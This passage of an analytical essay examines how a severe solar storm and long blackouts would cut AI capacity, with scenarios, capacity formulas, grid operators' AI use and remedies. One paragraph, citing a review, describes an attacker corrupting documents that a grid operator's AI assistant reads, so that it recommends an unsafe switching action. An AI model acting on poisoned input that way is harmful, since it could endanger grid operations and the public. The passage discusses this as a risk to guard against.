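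These outages also show little about how customers would switch providers during a long failure. When ChatGPT failed for 100 minutes, its rivals had only modest extra traffic to carry. If it failed for a month, far more customers would move, and the remaining companies would need enough chips to serve them. Organisations would also have time to test another model and rewrite their procedures, which few would attempt for a failure that engineers expect to fix within hours. During one outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa's IT department told people to try again in a few moments, and had not yet seen any direct effect on campus users.

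A long power cut would also take away most of the substitutes people used. The Korean participants turned to Google and to other people, and the AWS engineers worked from places with electricity. In a region without power, search engines, telephones and colleagues' laptops may be unavailable too.

The clearest sign of dependence in a short outage is probably the tasks that people do not attempt at all. The support agents and the Polish doctors had done their jobs before the tool arrived, so they had a level of unaided performance to return to. The Korean student had only ever coded with ChatGPT and would have to learn to code without it during the outage.

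## A worked scenario: a severe storm over the eastern United States

None of the AI outages of 2025 and 2026 coincided with a long power cut, and no storm as strong as those of 1859 and 1921 has struck a society that uses AI. Studying an AI outage and a long power cut together therefore requires a hypothetical storm. The inputs below are assumed round numbers, and the outcomes are inferred from events in Quebec, New Zealand and Virginia.

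Suppose a storm of the 1859 class begins on a weekday afternoon in January. Forecasters saw the CMEs leave the Sun two days earlier, but satellites confirm the storm's severity only about 20 minutes before it arrives. It hits hardest between Richmond and New York City, where about 30 million people live. CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026), reports widespread potential for grid failure on the East Coast in a 250-year storm.

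The storm could then go three ways:

- In a nine-hour collapse, harmonics and a shortage of reactive power bring down the grid within minutes, as in Quebec. Few large transformers burn out, and most people have power again by midnight.
- In scattered losses, the grid survives or restarts within a day, but 15 large transformers fail across several states. Replacing them takes months.
- In a three-week blackout, the losses cluster around the cities and damaged equipment delays the restart. Power returns area by area.

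The nine-hour collapse is the most likely of the three, if NERC's engineers are right that voltage instability is a bigger danger than mass transformer failure. The three-week blackout needs a very large storm and many weak transformers in the wrong places. If such a storm has a 3% chance per decade, and one in ten (a guess) causes a blackout this long, the chance of a three-week blackout is 0.3% per decade.

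### How much capacity can go missing

An AI company can lose some of its chips without turning anyone away, because it rarely uses all of them at once. Let u be the share of capacity in use before the storm and f the share that the storm removes. The company has 1 − f left to meet a demand of u, so

unmet demand = 1 − (1 − f)/u

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. If the company loses 30% of its capacity and was 75% busy, it can't meet 1 − 0.70/0.75, or about 7%, of demand. If it was 90% busy, the figure is about 22%.

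A loss of 30% is probably too high for the whole industry, but a company with three or four large sites could easily lose that much. Demand would also fall, since people without power send few requests. The last column is based on demand falling by a tenth, roughly the region's share of the US population.

| Capacity lost | Unmet demand, 75% busy | Unmet demand, 90% busy | 90% busy, a tenth of demand gone |
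| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 11% | 1% |
| 30% | 7% | 22% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% | 38% |

The formula assumes any free chip can do any customer's work. Often it can't, because a customer's records may exist only in the blacked-out region, or a contract or privacy law may forbid moving them. Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity, 75 of them busy, and loses a region with 30 units. That region was doing 22.5 units of work, and the other sites have 17.5 units to spare, so 5 units of work go undone. If half of the region's work can't move, 11.25 units go undone, or 15% of demand instead of 7%, while 6.25 units of capacity sit idle elsewhere. If 90 units were busy, the same restriction would make no difference, because the other sites would have too little spare capacity even for the work that could move.

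Licences can have a similar effect. A business that rents a proprietary model can't run it on another company's chips without the owner's permission. It could switch to a rival's model, but its prompts, software and checks may not work with the new one.

### Nine hours without power

In the shortest version of the scenario, most AI services would keep running after their local customers lost their connections. Most data centres hold at least 12 hours of fuel, while a home router or an office network stops when the power fails. Sites whose generators don't start, and AI campuses built without any, would go down immediately. If these sites make up a tenth of the region's capacity, the company in the example would lose 3% of its total capacity and could still serve everyone able to connect.

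People in the region would lose AI for about as long as they lost power. This would add little to the disruption, since they would also have no heating, lifts or card payments. The exceptions are places with their own generators, such as hospitals, where staff could keep working but might lose the network link to AI tools they use for notes or scheduling.

Some distant customers would face disruption for longer than nine hours, because a site that loses all power would take longer than the grid to recover, especially if a backlog built up as it did at AWS in October 2025. Some sites would also face a longer blackout than average. In Quebec, 17% of customers still had no power after nine hours, and a data centre in such an area with 12 hours of fuel would have little margin.

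### Months with fewer transformers

Losing scattered transformers would leave most people with electricity, because operators can route power around them. But the network could carry less power, and operators might have to ration it on cold evenings.

Data centres would be the obvious customers to cut off. On the morning of 22 July 2026, demand in Dominion's zone fell from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW when the data centres disconnected. If lost transformers reduced the network's capacity by a fifth, to about 13,960 MW, it could still supply everyone else on a similar day with the same data centres offline. This would work only if those data centres were on the same part of the grid as the lost transformers.

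Diesel generators can't replace the grid for months at a time, so AI companies would have to close data halls and move the work elsewhere. If they lost 5% of their capacity, the rest could absorb the work even if it was already 90% busy. The customers affected would be those whose data had to stay in the region and those who relied on a small provider with most of its chips there. They could lose their usual service for weeks, even if they still had power.

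The utility would also have to choose between local households and AI users in other states. Households should come first because much of the AI work can move to another state, while household demand can't. Essential AI services that can't move would need an exception.

### Three weeks without power

In the longest version of the scenario, people outside the region would notice the loss of AI when the fuel ran out. Without deliveries or load shedding, sites with 12 hours of diesel would stop on the first night, and those with 96 hours would stop on the fourth or fifth day. If the company in the example had been using 90% of its capacity and then lost 30% of that capacity, it would turn away 14% of the remaining demand for more than two weeks.

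That shortage would affect some users more than others. The company might cut off free users, limit everyone's requests, switch people to a smaller model or raise its prices. A paying customer with a strong contract might notice nothing.

The cost depends on how much work stops without AI. Suppose the dark region produces a tenth of the country's output and loses all of it. The other 90% of output comes from places with power, all of which use AI and can't get 13.6% of what they need (the 14% above, before rounding). If work that loses AI falls by a tenth, the extra loss is

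0.9 × 0.136 × 0.1 ≈ 1.2% of national output

on top of the 10% lost in the blackout. The loss of AI then adds about an eighth to the cost. If the affected work falls by half, it adds 6.1% of national output, or more than half the cost of the blackout itself. Companies would probably ration the least valuable uses first, which would make both figures smaller.

### When dependence becomes fragility

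An outage can take away the gains from AI, or, if workers have come to depend on it, leave them producing less than they did before AI. Suppose a worker produced 100 units a day before AI and 110 with it. If an outage returns the worker to 100, output falls by about a tenth, back to its level before AI. If the worker has lost practice and manages only 55, output falls by half, to well below that level.

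There is little evidence for such a steep fall, and even the much smaller drop among the Polish doctors may have had another cause. A steep fall is more plausible for people who have never done a task unaided, and for organisations that have cut the staff who used to do it.

Before AI, a blackout in Virginia had a limited effect on a hospital in Ohio, but now the hospital may lose an AI tool that runs in Virginia. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that when essential institutions share models or infrastructure, their failures can become correlated. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review by Australia's national science agency of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, add that such links may not appear in models of physical dependence. An emergency planner in Ohio could map every power line into the state and still miss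 the hospital's dependence on a data centre in Virginia.

The review is mainly about attacks and faults in AI systems, not storms, and it offers a framework rather than measurements. The point also applies to storms because the hospital loses the same service whatever the cause.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that "normal accidents" are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, which have little slack in time or capacity to deal with errors. The paper applies this theory to harm that AI causes, whereas a storm harms people by making AI unavailable. Slack helps in both cases, as the capacity sum shows.

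Spare capacity is expensive, though, because serving the same demand with chips 75% busy instead of 90% takes 20% more of them. Jackson argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage, because what counts over time is the benefit of AI minus the losses from its failures. For a storm this rare, few companies would buy a fifth more chips on that argument alone.

### AI in grid control rooms

Dependence on AI would be most dangerous if grid operators needed it to restore the power it runs on. So far, operators use AI mainly for forecasting, planning and office work.

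PJM staff use HyperQ, a tool built with Google's Tapestry, to help review applications to connect new power plants. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), lists outage planning, transformer health and operator training among other possible uses of AI. Khan rules out autonomous operation and writes that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, covers forecasting and systems that could recommend actions to control-room staff in real time.

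Local utilities are also using AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). Uneven results and the difficulty of auditing them are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards which information an AI system had used or why it acted as it did.

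To find out how far this has gone, New York's regulators ordered utilities on 17 September 2026 to report their AI use twice a year, with the first reports due in 60 days. They already know of uses including inspections, outage management and customer service, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reports their concern that AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

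Utilities must also state whether each system is generative AI or older machine learning, which matters in a blackout. A small forecasting model can run on a server in the control centre, which has its own backup power. A large generative model is more likely to run in another company's data centre, which may also be in the blackout area.

The core safety checks don't need AI. NERC's standards require operators to assess the grid's reliability every 30 minutes, according to a report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Operators use tools such as real-time contingency analysis, a conventional simulation that tests what would happen if a given line or generator failed. This analysis needs computers and live readings from the grid, which a blackout can also interrupt.

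Restoring the grid probably doesn't depend on AI today, because operators restart it with prepared plans, telephones and power stations that can start without power from the grid. The AI tools closest to that work are outage models, which help utilities decide where to send repair crews. Losing them would slow repairs, especially if nobody had recently planned crews' routes by hand, but it wouldn't stop the restart.

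This could change quickly. The Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time through its Genesis Mission programme (Larson 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Utilities should ask where each new tool runs and whether it can start without the grid, as they already do for power stations.

An AI tool that stays online during a storm can also cause problems. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals, procedures and notes on the network's layout. An attacker corrupts one of these documents, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. A storm could produce a similar error without an attacker, because lines trip so fast that the assistant's information about the network is soon out of date.

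In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose limiting AI's authority according to the task. They accept full automation where people are too slow, such as balancing load within milliseconds. They think a person should approve each action when restoring service, and people should set the goals and limits in disaster recovery, because AI handles variation resembling its training data but struggles with new kinds of crisis. The largest storm in a century would be one such crisis. They also acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgement, so people in charge are only useful if they have practised.

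### The case against the worry

Losing AI generally matters little to people without power, because most work stops in a blackout anyway. In the nine-hour version, they are nearly everyone affected. The three-week version also affects distant users who have power and could keep working if their AI tools were available.

A second reply is that data centres have better backup than almost any of their customers. *How Space Weather Could Bust The AI Boom*, a SpaceNews essay, instead describes data centres as unable to tolerate even brief outages, which can corrupt work, damage hardware or lose data. That seems overstated, since 3,800 MW of data centres in Virginia switched to backup in July 2026 and their users probably noticed nothing. The essay is right that backup can't carry a site through a prolonged blackout.

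The essay also warns that AI training can make power demand swing by hundreds of megawatts in an instant, and that such risks "multiply dramatically" in a severe storm. The swings are real, but the essay gives no calculation to show how much a storm would increase the risk. Companies can remove most of this risk by pausing training when the storm warning arrives.

Moving work to other regions works well where they have spare capacity and the customer's data can move too. When ChatGPT failed for 100 minutes in April 2026, its rivals handled the extra traffic, but losing 30% of capacity for three weeks would be much harder to cover.

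The most interesting reply is that AI could make the blackout itself less likely or shorter. Microsoft Research and others are building systems to forecast where a storm will do damage, and tools that assess transformer health might find weak units before a storm does. Suppose AI reduces the expected loss from blackouts by a share r, while dependence on AI raises the cost of each blackout by a share c. Society comes out ahead if

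(1 − r) × (1 + c) < 1

AI has to cut the expected loss by 11% if c is 12%, as in the milder case above, and by 38% if c is 61%. The estimates for an extreme storm in New Zealand suggest that planned switching and islanding together would reduce lost output by 11 to 12%. An AI forecast would have to add its saving to what operators can already achieve, so 11% looks feasible and 38% ambitious. The formula leaves out AI's benefits on ordinary days, which for most users would outweigh the cost of a rare storm.

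### Could any version end in permanent collapse?

In the usual collapse scenario, a storm causes a grid failure too large to repair in a reasonable time. The forum post *Auroras, space weather and the threat to critical infrastructure* notes that assessments range from a storm that would overwhelm global society to one that would cause a short, local blackout.

Sienicki and Sienicki usefully distinguish a severe disaster from an irreversible collapse, in which people permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. To show that such a collapse could happen, one has to explain how the damage spreads, why attempts to stop it fail, and why recovery fails too, with separate evidence for each.

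None of the three versions gets past the later steps. The three-week blackout could kill many people through cold, lack of water and interrupted medical care. But nine-tenths of Americans would still have power, crews and equipment could come from outside, and grids at low magnetic latitudes would be much less exposed. Rivers and colleagues estimated that even a once-in-10,000-years storm would cause long-term power loss for only about 1% of people in North America and Europe, though their method leaves out voltage collapse.

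AI could weaken recovery if people forgot how to build transformers, restart grids or run water works without it. To prevent recovery altogether, this would have to happen nearly everywhere, because any region that kept both its power and its skills could help the others. There is no sign of that today. The risk is a reason to preserve those skills in each country, but it doesn't make a storm an existential threat.

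### Remedies for each version

Protecting the grid helps in all three versions. The remedies below are for the companies that run AI services and the people who use them.

| Remedy | Nine-hour collapse | Scattered losses | Three-week blackout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spare capacity on other grids | Little effect | Takes over the displaced work | Largest benefit for distant users |
| Priority rules for computing | Rarely needed | Useful if power is rationed | Vital for essential services |
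| Drills without AI | Cover the first hours | Help customers who can't move their data | Help critical staff work for weeks |
| Local models | Work while batteries or generators last | Replace a lost supplier for simple tasks | Work only at sites with their own power |

A company can use the spare capacity for training that it can pause when the capacity is needed. Putting that capacity in orbit would create a different common cause of failure. Payload, a trade publication on the space industry, warns that one severe particle event could hit every computer in the same region of orbit.

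Giving essential users priority would take up little of an AI company's remaining capacity. If hospitals, water works, utilities and emergency services accounted for 5% of demand, a company that was 90% busy and lost half its capacity would still have more than ten times the capacity needed to serve them. Recognising their requests would be harder. A hospital may use software from one firm that rents a model from another, so the AI company sees only the software firm's account. Essential users would have to register in advance, and the software firm would have to label their requests.

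Drills are harder to justify by storms alone. An ordinary office that worked without AI on four of its 250 working days a year, and produced a tenth less on those days, would lose 0.16% of its annual output. The three-week version has a 0.3% chance of happening per decade, so even if losing AI halved the office's output, its expected annual loss from that version would be more than a hundred times smaller. Frequent software outages are a better reason for such an office to practise, and an hour or two might be enough.

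A mistake in a hospital or grid control room can kill people. The SpaceNews essay recommends that technology companies include severe storms in their continuity exercises and work with utilities on how data centres behave during storms. A joint exercise could simulate the failure of the AI tools, then the telephones, then the grid, because a test that removes only the AI leaves staff with substitutes they may not have in a real blackout.

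Local models, which run on the user's own equipment, suit the same places. Powering a 10 kW hospital server would take about 65 litres of diesel a day, roughly 0.5% of what a hospital drawing 2 MW would use. Staff could search guidelines or draft notes on it without a network connection. But someone has to install the model, load the hospital's documents and check its answers before the storm, and the model will probably be less capable than the one staff normally use.
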